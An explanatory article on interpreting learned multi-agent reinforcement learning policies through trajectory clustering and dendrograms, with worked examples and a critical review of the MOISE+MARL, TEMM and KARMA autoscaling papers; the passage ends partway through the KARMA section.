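# Interpreting learned multi-agent policies through trajectory clustering and hierarchical visualisation

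## From recorded behaviour to clusters and trees

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, players in a video game, or controllers that decide how many copies of a web service to run. Each agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights how the agent will behave.

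In trajectory clustering, researchers record what trained agents do, group similar recordings, and study the groups instead of the network. Hierarchical visualisation then arranges the groups so that a reader can move between coarse and fine detail, either down a tree whose branches split into smaller groups or from a map of the whole team to a map of each agent. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) sorts interpretability research on reinforcement learning into work on which inputs drove a single decision, work on how training shaped the agent, and work that summarises a policy's behaviour over the long run. Trajectory clustering belongs in the third category.

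### What a reward curve leaves out

Researchers usually report a trained team's performance as a curve of its return, the sum of rewards over an episode, against training time. A rising curve means that the team is getting better at whatever earns reward, but it does not show how the team does so.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) measures how differently teams with similar returns can behave. In its test environment, agents pick tasks scattered over a grid. When several pick the same task, the nearest keeps it and the others must stand idle for a step. The researchers trained teams with a range of algorithms in nine versions of this environment and made 276 pairwise comparisons between algorithms. In 121 of these, the average returns were within 1% of each other, yet 38 of the 121 pairs differed at least twofold in forced idling, and nine differed at least fivefold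 in idling, task conflicts or both. Because the original reward may not have encouraged efficient coordination, the researchers also retrained three of the algorithms with a penalty for losing a conflict. Conflict rates fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, while the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4% in each case. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) opens with a similar example, in which two training runs have near-equal reward but distinct behaviour.

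As one remedy, Cardei and colleagues propose counting other things besides reward. They acknowledge that someone has to decide beforehand which events to count, and that a single count can mislead. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, teams trained with an algorithm called MAPPO had a blocked-move rate of 0.0016, against 0.0227 for the related algorithm IPPO. The MAPPO teams had fewer blocked moves because they were hardly working, making 0.12 deliveries per episode against 2.7 for IPPO.

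Clustering needs recordings and a rule for measuring how similar two recordings are, but no list of events. It still involves judgement, mostly in choosing that rule.

### Policies, trajectories and partial views

An episode is one run of the environment from start to finish. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of one agent's observations (or states) and actions in an episode, and a joint trajectory combines the trajectories of all agents in the same episode. If one agent adds capacity only in episodes where its neighbour removes some, the joint trajectories will show this pattern, which can't be seen in either agent's trajectories alone.

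Agents usually see only part of their environment. The standard model for a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In this model, as described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024), no agent observes the environment's true state directly. At each step, all agents act at once on their own local information, the state changes, each agent gets its own new observation, and the team receives one shared reward. Because a single observation may omit what matters, a policy that reacts only to the latest one can be arbitrarily worse than a policy that uses the history. A policy is therefore in effect a table from histories to actions, and the table grows very quickly. Two possible observations and four steps give 15 observation histories, while ten observations and twenty steps give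 more than 10^19. A table that long is impractical to read row by row, but a recording contains only the rows that the agent actually visits.

### Recording, and choosing what to compare

The first step is to switch learning off, run the policies for many episodes, and log every agent at every step. The choice of episodes limits what the later analysis can show. For example, if no episode contains a traffic surge, the clusters will not include the agents' response to one.

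The next choice is what to compare. *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025), in which agents adjust the capacity of cloud services, compares sequences of actions to find roles and visited states to find goals. A role is a recurring pattern of actions that marks an agent's part in the team, and the method assumes that agents in the same role act alike. It also assumes that agents with the same goal pass through at least one similar state, even if they get there by different routes. Another option is to compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent a step or a whole trajectory so that similar ones lie close together. Embeddings can handle long and messy recordings, but they make it hard to explain what "close" means.

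A small invented case is enough to follow the remaining steps. Four agents each manage one service. The log holds the number of replicas (running copies of the service) that each agent adds or removes at four successive steps:

- A = (0, 0, 2, 2)
- B = (0, 2, 2, 2)
- C = (−1, −1, 0, 0)
- D = (−1, 0, 0, 0)

By eye, A and B scale up, with A starting a step later, while C and D trim a little and stop.

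### How far apart are two sequences?

The simplest distance compares the sequences step by step and adds up the absolute differences. A and B differ only at the second step, by 2, so their distance is 2. This measure treats a one-step delay as a real difference.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that allows either sequence to be stretched in time before the comparison. It pairs up steps under a few rules. The first steps of both sequences form a pair, and so do the last. From one pair to the next, the path moves forward by one step in either sequence or in both, and it never goes back. Every step therefore has at least one partner, and some have several. The cost of a path is the sum of the differences over its pairs, and the DTW distance is the cost of the cheapest path. A computer finds it without trying every path, by filling in a table cell by cell:

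cost(i, j) = |A(i) − B(j)| + the smallest of cost(i−1, j), cost(i, j−1) and cost(i−1, j−1)

The bottom corner of the table holds the answer. For A and B, one cheapest path runs as follows.

| Pair | Step of A | Step of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first (0) | first (0) | 0 |
| 2 | second (0) | first (0) | 0 |
| 3 | third (2) | second (2) | 0 |
| 4 | fourth (2) | third (2) | 0 |
| 5 | fourth (2) | fourth (2) | 0 |

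B's first step serves twice, to cover A's longer wait, and A's last step serves twice to cover B's longer climb. The total is 0. No such luck with A and C. Each of A's two 2s lies at least 2 away from anything in C, and each of C's two −1s lies at least 1 away from anything in A, so no path costs less than 6. The straight pairing achieves exactly that. The full set of DTW distances is:

| | A | B | C | D |
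|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Two agents at a distance of 0 can still differ. B adds six replicas in total and A adds four, a difference that could decide whether a service survives a surge. If the log had held running totals instead of changes, A would be (0, 0, 2, 4) and B (0, 2, 4, 6), and their DTW distance would be 2, while C and D would be 3 apart.

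The distances in the table also violate the triangle inequality. B is 0 from A and A is 6 from C, but B is 8 from C, which is more than the total distance through A. Ordinary geometric distance always satisfies this inequality, and some clustering methods assume that it holds.

Normalisation rescales sequences before they are compared. *Comparing Clustering Approaches for Smart Meter Time Series* (2024) points out that the representation, the distance and the normalisation together determine how items lie relative to one another. All three are set before clustering starts. A common method shifts each sequence to mean zero and scales it to unit variance. Holder, Bagnall and Lines (2024), in *On time series clustering with k-means*, normalise every series for consistency, though they acknowledge that the distinguishing features may lie in the scale. This method fails badly on the four agents.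 A and C both become (−1, −1, 1, 1), and B and D both become roughly (−1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so each agent that adds replicas becomes indistinguishable from one that removes them.

### Growing a tree and cutting it

Hierarchical clustering starts with every trajectory in a group of its own, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. Between two single trajectories, "closest" is plain enough. Between groups it needs a linkage rule:

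- Single linkage takes the distance between the two nearest members.
- Complete linkage takes the distance between the two farthest members.
- Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs with one member in each group.
- Ward's rule merges the groups whose union adds least to the squared spread within groups.

With the DTW table, A merges with B and C with D, both at distance 0. Under average linkage the two pairs then merge at (6 + 5 + 8 + 7) / 4 = 6.5. Single linkage would put that last merge at 5 and complete linkage at 8. The tree has the same shape in all three cases because the groups are so clear. On messier data, the choice of rule can change the groups. According to *Clustering*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, single linkage is the worst of the four linkage rules for uneven cluster sizes, with one cluster containing nearly everything. Ward's rule gives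 the most even sizes, but the library offers it only with Euclidean distance. *Clustering* suggests average linkage for other distances, which makes it a natural choice for DTW.

A dendrogram is the tree that records these merges, with branch height showing the distance at which groups joined. Under DTW, the tree for the four agents has two merges at height 0 and one at 6.5. The wide gap between these heights is the evidence for two groups. Under the step-by-step distance, A and B merge at 2 and C and D at 1, while the top merge stays at 6.5 because all four distances between the pairs happen to be the same. The two groups are therefore visible with either distance in this example, and DTW only makes the separation clearer.

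To get a flat list of clusters, the analyst cuts the tree at some height and takes each branch below the cut as a cluster. A cut at 3 gives {A, B} and {C, D}; a cut at 7 gives a single cluster of four. The algorithm does not determine where to cut. In Stanford NLP's *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering*, from an online textbook, a tree of 30 news documents yields 24 clusters at one level and 12 at another. Soulé and colleagues tune the number of clusters by trial, to reduce noise and avoid roles that are too crude. That is sensible, but it means the number of roles in the result depends partly on the analyst.

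### k-means

The main alternative, k-means, divides the items into k clusters without building a tree. The analyst chooses k, and the algorithm picks k starting centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances from items to their centres.

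With k = 2 and A and C as the starting centres, B joins A, D joins C, and the centres move to (0, 1, 2, 2) and (−1, −0.5, 0, 0). The next round changes nothing. If the starting centres are A and B instead, C and D both join A in the first round. A then moves to B's cluster in the second round, because its squared distance to that centre is 4, against 4.1 to its own, and the clusters end up the same as before. With larger data sets, the algorithm can settle on a poor solution that depends on where it started, so people usually run it several times and keep the best result.

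The centre (0, 1, 2, 2) describes an agent that adds one replica at the second step, but no agent in the log ever added one replica. This behaviour appears only because k-means averaged, step by step, agents that acted at different times. Averages of visited states, such as processor load or queue length, are easier to defend, which may be one reason why k-means is better suited to finding goals than roles.

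Using DTW to assign series to centres in k-means leaves open how to average them. Holder and colleagues describe a well-known variant that still averages the series time step by time step, and a later one, DTW barycentre averaging, that changes the averaging too. No two of the published experiments they tabulate use the same combination of starting and stopping rules. The sentence "we clustered the trajectories with k-means" therefore leaves the distance measure, the averaging method, and the starting and stopping rules unspecified.

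### Maps in two dimensions

With hundreds of trajectories, a dendrogram gets crowded, so researchers often draw a scatter plot instead, with one dot per trajectory. Real trajectories have far more than two dimensions, so researchers must first reduce them to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the plane where they spread out most. The more popular t-SNE turns the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours, then moves the dots around the page until their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP is another non-linear method in wide use.

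These maps are good at separating clusters that exist, but clusters on the map do not imply clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves this by showing that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE outputs unchanged. The squared straight-line distances among the four agents run from 1 (C and D) to 18 (B and C). If we add 1,000 to each, all the distances lie between 31.6 and 31.9. The agents are then almost equidistant, with almost nothing left to cluster, but t-SNE would draw the same picture. A dendrogram built from these new distances, rather than from the map, would show all the merges close together at heights just below 32. Bergam and colleagues show the same contrast on real single-cell data.

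t-SNE provably cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In experiments, distant outliers often landed inside the ordinary clusters, so a t-SNE map can hide a single agent that behaves unlike the rest. In some high-dimensional data sets, adding one badly placed point made two clear clusters disappear from the map.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts commonly read the gaps between clusters as real distances, in projections that do not preserve those distances. Repeated runs on the same data can also produce different projections. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) proposes showing several runs together so that viewers can see which features recur. It is safer to cluster on the original distances and use the projection only to view the result.

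### Naming the clusters, and purity

In the last step, a person looks at the cluster {A, B}, sees that both agents add replicas, and labels it "scales up". Soulé and colleagues do this by hand whenever a cluster matches none of their existing roles.

If some trajectories have known true labels, researchers can check the clusters against them. The most common score is cluster purity, the share of trajectories whose true label is the most frequent one in their cluster. Suppose ten trajectories fall into two clusters of five. The first has four labelled "scales up" and one labelled "trims", and the second has one labelled "scales up" and four labelled "trims". Purity is (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8.

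That is less impressive than it sounds, because purity cannot fall below 0.5 with two equally common labels, however senseless the clusters are. Purity also rises with the number of clusters and reaches its maximum of 1 when every item has its own cluster. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* makes this its main objection and suggests normalised mutual information as a correction. This measures how much the clusters reveal about the labels and divides by a term that grows with the number of clusters. On ten items the correction is too small, since the two sensible clusters score 0.28 and ten clusters of one score 0.46. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement over pairs of items and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, gives 0.28 and 0 respectively.

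All these scores measure agreement with a given set of labels. Holder and colleagues describe a data set of hand movements by two actors, who either point a gun or point a finger. Clusters that perfectly separate the gestures score 100% against the official labels, while clusters that perfectly separate the actors score 50%, although the difference between the actors is just as real. Similarly, a clustering of agents that groups episodes by workload, the demand placed on the system, could score poorly against role labels and still reflect a real difference between episodes.

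## Inferring roles and goals in four simulated teams

Purity and similar scores need true labels, which trained teams rarely have. Researchers can supply them by giving each agent a role before training, then check whether clustering recovers the roles from the recordings. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues do this in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their framework, MOISE+MARL, imposes roles and goals on agents during training, and their analysis method, TEMM (Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL), then infers roles and goals from the trajectories.

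The researchers observe that trained agents often behave as if they had roles and goals, even when nobody has assigned any. They warn that assuming every trained team is organised this way would be misleading, so they propose a score, organisational fit, for how closely agents' behaviour matches the roles and goals inferred from it.

### Roles and goals during training

MOISE+ is an older model for describing organisations of software agents. It covers groups, communication links, plans and more, but MOISE+MARL needs only three parts of it: roles, missions, and the permissions and obligations that tie a role to a mission for some period. A mission is a set of intermediate goals. The user turns roles and goals into rules about trajectories, which the group calls constraint guides:

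- A role action guide takes the agent's history and latest observation and returns the actions that the role allows.
- A role reward guide subtracts a penalty when the agent picks an action outside that set.
- A goal reward guide adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a sequence that marks the goal.

In a cooking game, for example, an assistant's action guide might allow chopping and forbid serving, while a goal guide might add a bonus whenever the history contains a finished soup. Users couldn't list every history that should trigger a rule, so they can write a pattern instead. One of the group's examples matches any history that contains a particular observation and action, followed by at most two repeats of a second observation and action.

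Constraint hardness is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strictly an action guide applies. At each step the framework draws a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is below the hardness, the agent must choose from the role's actions. Otherwise it may choose any action. An agent with hardness 0.7 can therefore choose any action on about 30% of its steps, while an agent with the default hardness of 1 must always choose from its role's actions.

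The formula in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round. As written, it would let an agent with hardness 1 take any action. In the results, agents with hardness 1 never broke a rule, which fits the description in the text. The text and the formula also differ on the penalty, which the text multiplies by the hardness and the formula by one minus the hardness. Here the formula makes more sense, because an agent that cannot break a rule needs no penalty for breaking it.

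For goals, the framework multiplies the bonus by 1 / (1 − p + ε), where p is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the multiplier is 10 for an obligatory mission and about 0.9 for a permitted one. An agent can still ignore an obligation, but it gives up a lot of reward.

### How TEMM finds roles

TEMM begins after training. The agents play a number of test episodes, and TEMM applies hierarchical clustering to their histories. It defines a role as a policy whose histories all contain a common longest sequence. Three short invented histories from a kitchen show the idea:

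- fetch, chop, pass, chop
- fetch, chop, pass, wait
- fetch, cook, plate, serve

The first two share "fetch, chop, pass", while all three share only "fetch". In the dendrogram, the first two histories would merge low down and the third would join them higher up. An analyst could call the lower group "assistant" and the upper one "kitchen worker". The assistant does everything that the general role requires and more, so it inherits from the general role. (The paper's own definition puts the inheriting role's sequence inside the parent's, which would make the specialised role the shorter one. This looks like another reversal.)

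The definition is demanding, because one history in which the assistant drops an onion and starts again can shorten the common sequence for the whole group. But agents with little in common may still share a step of waiting. The result therefore depends heavily on which histories are grouped together, and so on the distance and the linkage rule. Soulé and colleagues describe TEMM informally and leave these details to their published code.

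### How TEMM finds goals and missions

To infer goals, TEMM uses joint observations, which combine what all the agents observe at the same step. It turns each joint trajectory into a graph with arrows from each joint observation to the next, then merges the graphs. It also represents the joint observations as vectors and uses k-means to find routes that the agents commonly follow. It then samples joint observations from each route as goals. A good candidate is a bottleneck, the narrowest set of joint observations through which the team seems to move together. Another option is to sample evenly along routes that vary little.

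Under this definition, a goal is something that successful agents pass through, whether or not unsuccessful agents do too. In the kitchen game, the onion shelf could count as a goal even if every team passes it, including teams that never serve a soup.

TEMM then arranges the goals into plans. MOISE+ can link goals in sequence, as alternatives, or in parallel, but TEMM infers only the first two. This is a real limitation for a method that describes teams, since much of what teams do involves working on different things at once.

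A mission is the set of goals that one or more agents accomplish. TEMM records an obligation if agents in a role fulfil only the goals of one mission during some period, and a permission if they may fulfil other goals as well. "Obligation" is a strong word for this evidence, since an agent may have chopped onions in every test episode only because no episode called for anything else.

### From gaps to a score

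Organisational fit is the sum of structural fit and functional fit. Structural fit is based on the gap between the agents' sequences and those of the inferred roles. Functional fit is based on the distance between the agents' joint observations and those of the inferred goals. (The paper prints "structural" for both, but its later text makes clear that the second is functional.)

The values of this sum are hard to interpret. A gap shrinks as the match improves, whereas the reported fit grows, so some step must convert one into the other. The paper gives no formula for that step and no range for the result. The best score in the experiments, 0.91, is less than half the maximum if each part runs from 0 to 1 and the sum can reach 2, but it is close to perfect if the sum has been rescaled to a maximum of 1.

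### The experiment

The researchers used four simulated environments. In Predator-Prey, several predators must cooperate to catch prey. In Overcooked-AI, a chef, an assistant and a server prepare and deliver dishes. The third environment, which the researchers built themselves, is a warehouse with transporters and inventory managers. In the fourth, defenders protect a computer network, including the links between drones in a swarm, from attackers.

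In each environment, the group trained teams without roles or goals using four algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO, Q-Mix and COMA), and ran every combination in five parallel instances. The group then used the algorithm with the highest reward in each environment to train a new team with roles and goals, at hardness 1. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the team without roles and goals, and the second is for the team with them.

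| Environment | Algorithm | Reward | Spread of reward (standard deviation) | Rule violations | Robustness | Organisational fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | MADDPG | 200.1 → 245.8 | 21.5 → 15.2 | 12.3% → 0% | 0.65 → 0.83 | 0.43 → 0.87 |
| Overcooked-AI | MAPPO | 348.2 → 391.2 | 15.6 → 10.4 | 7.1% → 0% | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| Warehouse | Q-Mix | 257.4 → 307.1 | 18.9 → 13.8 | 7.8% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.90 |
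| Cyber-defence | COMA | 162.4 → 188.9 | 17.3 → 11.2 | 12.2% → 0% | 0.67 → 0.80 | 0.45 → 0.83 |

Fit rises by 80% or more in every environment. The relative rise is largest in Predator-Prey, where fit about doubles, from 0.43 to 0.87. Soulé and colleagues call this a "44% increase", but it is a rise of 44 points. For Overcooked-AI they give the relative change, 89%, so comparing the two percentages would wrongly suggest that roles and goals helped far more in Overcooked-AI.

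The teams with roles and goals also earned between 12% and 23% more reward, their rewards varied less, and their robustness scores were higher. The group defines robustness as the ability to keep up performance in "a series of challenging scenarios" but does not describe the scenarios, so we cannot tell from the score which disturbances the teams would withstand.

Violations fell to zero at hardness 1 because the framework removes the forbidden actions. At hardness 0, the violation rates were 7.1% in Overcooked-AI and 7.8% in the warehouse, exactly the same as for the teams without roles. Under the formula, an agent with hardness 0 receives the full penalty for each violation, which should discourage at least some of them. Perhaps the penalty had no effect, or the code follows the text rather than the formula, in which case the penalty at hardness 0 is zero. The group may also have reused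 the figures from the teams without roles.

Violation rates were low even before any roles were in force. If the rate counts steps, the first teams already followed the rules on about nine steps in ten. The roles would then have ruled out only a small share of what the agents were doing, so it is surprising that fit nearly doubled.

Soulé and colleagues also conclude that their framework suits MADDPG and MAPPO better than Q-Mix, a value-based algorithm, because Q-Mix gives less stable behaviour. Their numbers don't really support this, since with roles and goals in place, rewards varied less under Q-Mix (standard deviation 13.8) than under MADDPG (15.2). The table also reports each algorithm in a different environment, so a difference between two rows could come from the algorithm or the environment.

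### Roles without goals

In three of the environments, the group also trained teams under a variant called AGR+MARL, which has roles but no explicit goals. Placing those results between the two columns of the main experiment shows roughly what roles and explicit goals each add.

| Environment | Measure | Neither | Roles only | Roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | Fit | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
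| | Reward | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
| Overcooked-AI | Fit | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| | Reward | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Warehouse | Fit | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| | Reward | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |

Roles alone account for only about a quarter of the rise in fit, and in Overcooked-AI they add almost nothing to the reward. Most of the improvement appears when goals come in. (The paper calls 0.91 "33% higher" than 0.58, which again confuses points with per cent. It is 57% higher.)

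The researchers take these results as evidence that intermediate goals matter. This is plausible, because a cook rewarded for chopping an onion has a signal to learn from long before the first dish goes out. But MOISE+MARL adds the goal bonuses to the reward, and the researchers do not state whether their reported totals include them. If they do, some of the extra reward is just the bonus. Scoring all the teams on the original reward alone would easily have ruled this out.

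The rise in fit has a similar problem. Goal bonuses pull agents towards particular observations, so their joint trajectories should bunch together there, which should raise functional fit. The paper reports only the sum of functional and structural fit, so readers can't tell whether structural fit rose too.

### Does a high fit mean that the roles are right?

TEMM infers roles from a set of trajectories and then measures how well the same trajectories match those roles. A high fit therefore shows that the behaviour is regular enough to summarise as a few patterns, but not that those patterns are the right description or that the agents would keep to them in new episodes.

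Any restriction on what agents can do also makes their behaviour more regular. Roles that forbade a random tenth of each agent's actions would leave the agents fewer ways to differ from one episode to the next, their common sequences might well get longer, and their fit could rise. The experiments include no such control, so they cannot separate the effect of sensible roles from that of having fewer options.

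The consistency score avoids part of this circularity. It compares the inferred roles and goals with the ones the researchers had assigned, so it is the closest thing here to a check against true labels. It was 0.81 in Predator-Prey, 0.89 in Overcooked-AI, 0.88 in the warehouse and 0.76 in cyber-defence. These scores are encouraging, but the paper gives neither a formula nor the score that a random grouping would get. The test is also fairly easy, because at hardness 1 the agents could not depart from the rules that TEMM was supposed to find. A harder test would lower the hardness and see how soon TEMM stops recovering the roles. The group trained teams at lower hardness but reports only their violation rates.

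Manual tuning makes the scores harder to interpret. Soulé and colleagues again set the clustering parameters by hand, and they advise users to review the inferred roles and goals and remove any remaining noise. Any analyst would do something similar, but these analysts knew which roles they had assigned and could easily have stopped adjusting the clustering when it started to look right. They also do not state whether they used the same settings for both teams in each pair.

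The framework maps agents to roles one-to-one, so no two agents share a role. If that held in the experiments, a clustering that merely recognised which agent produced each history would recover the roles perfectly, and telling agents apart is much easier than finding a role that several agents share. The experiments may have allowed shared roles, however, since Predator-Prey has several predators but apparently only one predator role. A sample script in the project's code guide, *MOISE MARL*, also gives one role to two agents.

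A stronger version of the study would infer the roles from half of the test episodes and measure fit on the other half, with the settings chosen by someone who had not seen the assigned roles. It would also include some of the dendrograms that TEMM produces for roles and the transition graphs it produces for goals. The paper shows neither for any of its teams, so readers can't judge whether they would help a person understand what the agents are doing. The researchers did watch the agents in environments they could visualise, such as Predator-Prey, and found that they behaved as their roles required. This is useful evidence that the agents adopted their roles, but not much evidence about the dendrograms.

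The group designed the roles to cover every observation that could arise, so the agents always had a rule to follow, and it acknowledges that this may have introduced bias. It expects the framework to work less well where roles are unclear or change over time. It also notes that TEMM takes a lot of computation, which may rule out real-time use. In preliminary results, training time grew almost in proportion to the number of constraints.

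### Teams without assigned roles

The people who most need a method like TEMM have a trained team but don't know its roles. Soulé and colleagues report on such teams in *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (2025), which describes PRAHOM, a predecessor of TEMM. PRAHOM infers roles from five episodes using several techniques, including dendrograms, PCA maps and counts of how often agents take each action. The group applied it to four environments without imposing any roles, with mixed results.

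In Pistonball, a row of identical pistons pushes a ball from right to left. Most of the pistons' histories fell in one corner of the PCA map, and the group concluded, correctly but predictably, that the pistons share a single role. In a game with knights, archers and zombies, the knights tended to approach the zombies and the archers to back away. The group describes the roles in this game, and in a version of Predator-Prey, as "inherently differentiated", meaning that the environment had already made the agents different.

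No clear roles emerged in the fourth environment, a drone swarm under attack by malware. It was the only one of the four where it was not fairly obvious in advance which roles to expect. The agents' performance was also much less stable than in the other environments, even with some constraints in place. Given how a role is defined, we would expect unstable agents to lack clear roles, because their behaviour has little in common from one episode to the next.

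The analysis of the swarm was still useful. Drones often seemed to suspect neighbours that sent messages, and a defender within range of a suspected drone tended to switch off its communication and turn it back on later. The researchers discarded what they considered noise and wrote a simple decision tree by hand from the remaining patterns. Its mean score was about −2000, close to the top five scores, and people could read and check it, unlike the original networks. The researchers did not compare it with a tree written without the analysis, so it is uncertain how much the patterns contributed. They also warn that PRAHOM's results may be incomplete or noisy.

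These results are hard to reconcile with the fit scores. Among the teams trained without roles in the later study, Predator-Prey had a fit of 0.43 and cyber-defence 0.45. If fit measured how clearly a team divides into roles, Predator-Prey should score well above cyber-defence, where the group had found no clear roles. The environments and algorithms differ somewhat between the two studies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an analyst can learn very little from a fit of 0.45 about whether a team has roles worth naming.

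### Later work by the group

The group has since made TEMM one stage of a longer design process. *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* describes four activities: modelling the environment, training agents under organisational constraints, analysing their behaviour, and transferring the result to a real system. The group's CybMASDE software platform supports the same process, and its analysis module includes trajectory clustering and a tool called Auto-TEMM.

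Soulé prepared a doctoral thesis on this work at the LCIS laboratory in Valence, France, and defended it in November 2025. According to the abstract published by LCIS, he applied the process to a drone swarm, a company's computer infrastructure and a set of cloud services, and achieved better resilience and adaptability than centralised approaches. For future work, he proposes using latent representations, the compressed vectors that a neural network computes internally, to support the analysis of roles and goals. That might help with noisy behaviour, where a search for exact common sequences fails, but a role defined by a region of such vectors would be harder to explain than one defined by "fetch, chop, pass".

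## A team that scales cloud services under changing load

Soulé and colleagues have also tried roles and missions on the practical problem of keeping cloud services running while demand changes and attackers interfere. Their framework, KARMA (Kubernetes Autoscaling with Resilient Multi-Agent system), trains agents in a simulated copy of a Kubernetes cluster, analyses their behaviour, and then lets them control the real one. The analysis mainly groups similar trajectories and draws the groups as a tree, and the researchers describe it as "ensuring interpretability, alignment with goals, and resilience to dynamic workloads".

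The experiments support a narrower claim, that recordings of agents confined to different roles sort fairly well by role. The evidence about changing workloads comes from other measurements, and no experiment tests whether the tree helps anyone understand the team.

### Pods, replicas and the standard autoscaler

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. Its smallest unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers, the packages in which an application's processes run. A deployment keeps a chosen number of identical pods, called replicas, running. Pods run on machines called worker nodes.

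Autoscaling means changing capacity automatically as demand changes. Horizontal scaling adds or removes pods, while vertical scaling gives existing pods more processor time or memory. KARMA's agents scale only horizontally, as does the standard tool that they replace. By default, that tool compares a measurement such as processor use with a target every 15 seconds. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a page in the official documentation, gives the basic rule:

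new replicas = current replicas × current value / target value, rounded up

If four replicas run at 90% of their requested processor time and the target is 60%, the rule scales them to six. It makes no change when the ratio of actual to target use is within 10% of 1. When removing replicas, it uses the highest number it recommended in the last five minutes, so a brief lull does not reduce a service's capacity.

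Anyone can check this rule by hand, but it reacts only after the measurement has changed, and it treats each service separately. In a chain of services, adding replicas to the first can push more requests onto the second, which may already have a queue. Learned policies could do better, but the operator would lose the one-line formula, and the analysis phase has to make up for that loss.

### A simulated copy of the cluster

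Agents that learn by trial and error would do a lot of damage on a live cluster, so KARMA builds a digital twin, a simulation based on recordings of the real cluster. The twin describes each deployment with nine numbers: an identifier, the counts of running, desired and failed pods, the requests still in the queue, processor use, memory use, and traffic in and out. A defending agent chooses a service and adds or removes up to three replicas. A simulated attacker chooses an entry point and raises or lowers the traffic there. It can also corrupt the incoming data, which raises the probability of a crash by up to 0.2.

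To find the next state, the twin searches its recordings for the current state and actions. If it finds a match, it returns the state that followed. Otherwise, a small neural network predicts the next state. Several of the measurements are continuous, so exact matches must be rare and the network probably predicts most of the next states.

Training minimises the network's squared error, and Soulé and colleagues do not mention rescaling the measurements first. Without rescaling, a memory prediction that is wrong by 100 mebibytes adds 10,000 to the error, while missing three failed pods adds only 9. The twin could then be least reliable at predicting crashes, which one of the four agents handles.

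The twin's reported accuracy is 94.9% with the network and 83.5% without it. Accuracy here means performance on the real cluster divided by performance in the simulation, not the share of correct predictions. With the network, the agents did about 5% worse on the real cluster than in the twin. That is encouraging for deployment, although a twin can get average performance right and still get the course of an attack wrong. This matters for the clustering too, because KARMA's analysis comes before deployment, so the clustered trajectories presumably come from the twin.

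### The resilience reward

All the defenders work towards operational resilience, a weighted sum of five measurements. Each has a weight of 0.2:

- the share of requests that succeed
- the share of pods that have not failed
- one minus the ratio of latency to the highest acceptable latency, with the ratio capped at 1
- the share of entry points that are available
- outgoing traffic as a share of expected traffic, also capped at 1

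The attacker receives the negative of this score. (The printed equations give the attacker the positive score, which would reward it for protecting the cluster. This must be a slip.)

Suppose 90% of requests succeed, 5% of pods have failed, latency is at 40% of its limit, every entry point is up, and traffic is at 80% of the expected level. Resilience is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.95 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.85. Now suppose half the entry points are down, but 95% of the requests that arrive succeed, no pods have failed, latency is at 5% of its limit, and traffic is at 85%. The score is again 0.85, so operators can't use the reward to tell which of these clusters they have, though most would want to know.

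The shared reward includes no penalty for running replicas, so agents have little incentive to remove idle pods until the node runs short of capacity.

### Four roles with one tool

KARMA divides the work among four roles, each with one mission. One role handles distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many sources. KARMA imposes the roles and missions through the role and goal guides that Soulé and colleagues developed for MOISE+MARL, but constraints are now either hard (hardness 1) or soft (hardness 0). Under soft constraints, an agent can take any action, and the framework adjusts the agent's reward according to whether it complied.

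| Role | Condition it watches for | What its mission rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck manager | More than 30 requests waiting at a service, or far more traffic coming in than going out | Fewer waiting requests |
| DDoS manager | Request rate and recent change in traffic both above a threshold | Less downtime and lower latency |
| Failure manager | A pod failing more often than a set limit | Less downtime from failures |
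| Resource manager | Total processor use above 90% | Lower processor and memory use by critical services |

All four agents can act only by changing a replica count. The DDoS manager's mission is to isolate affected services, but it has no action that blocks traffic. The roles can therefore differ only in which services the agents scale, when, and in which direction. Any clusters in the action sequences must come from those differences.

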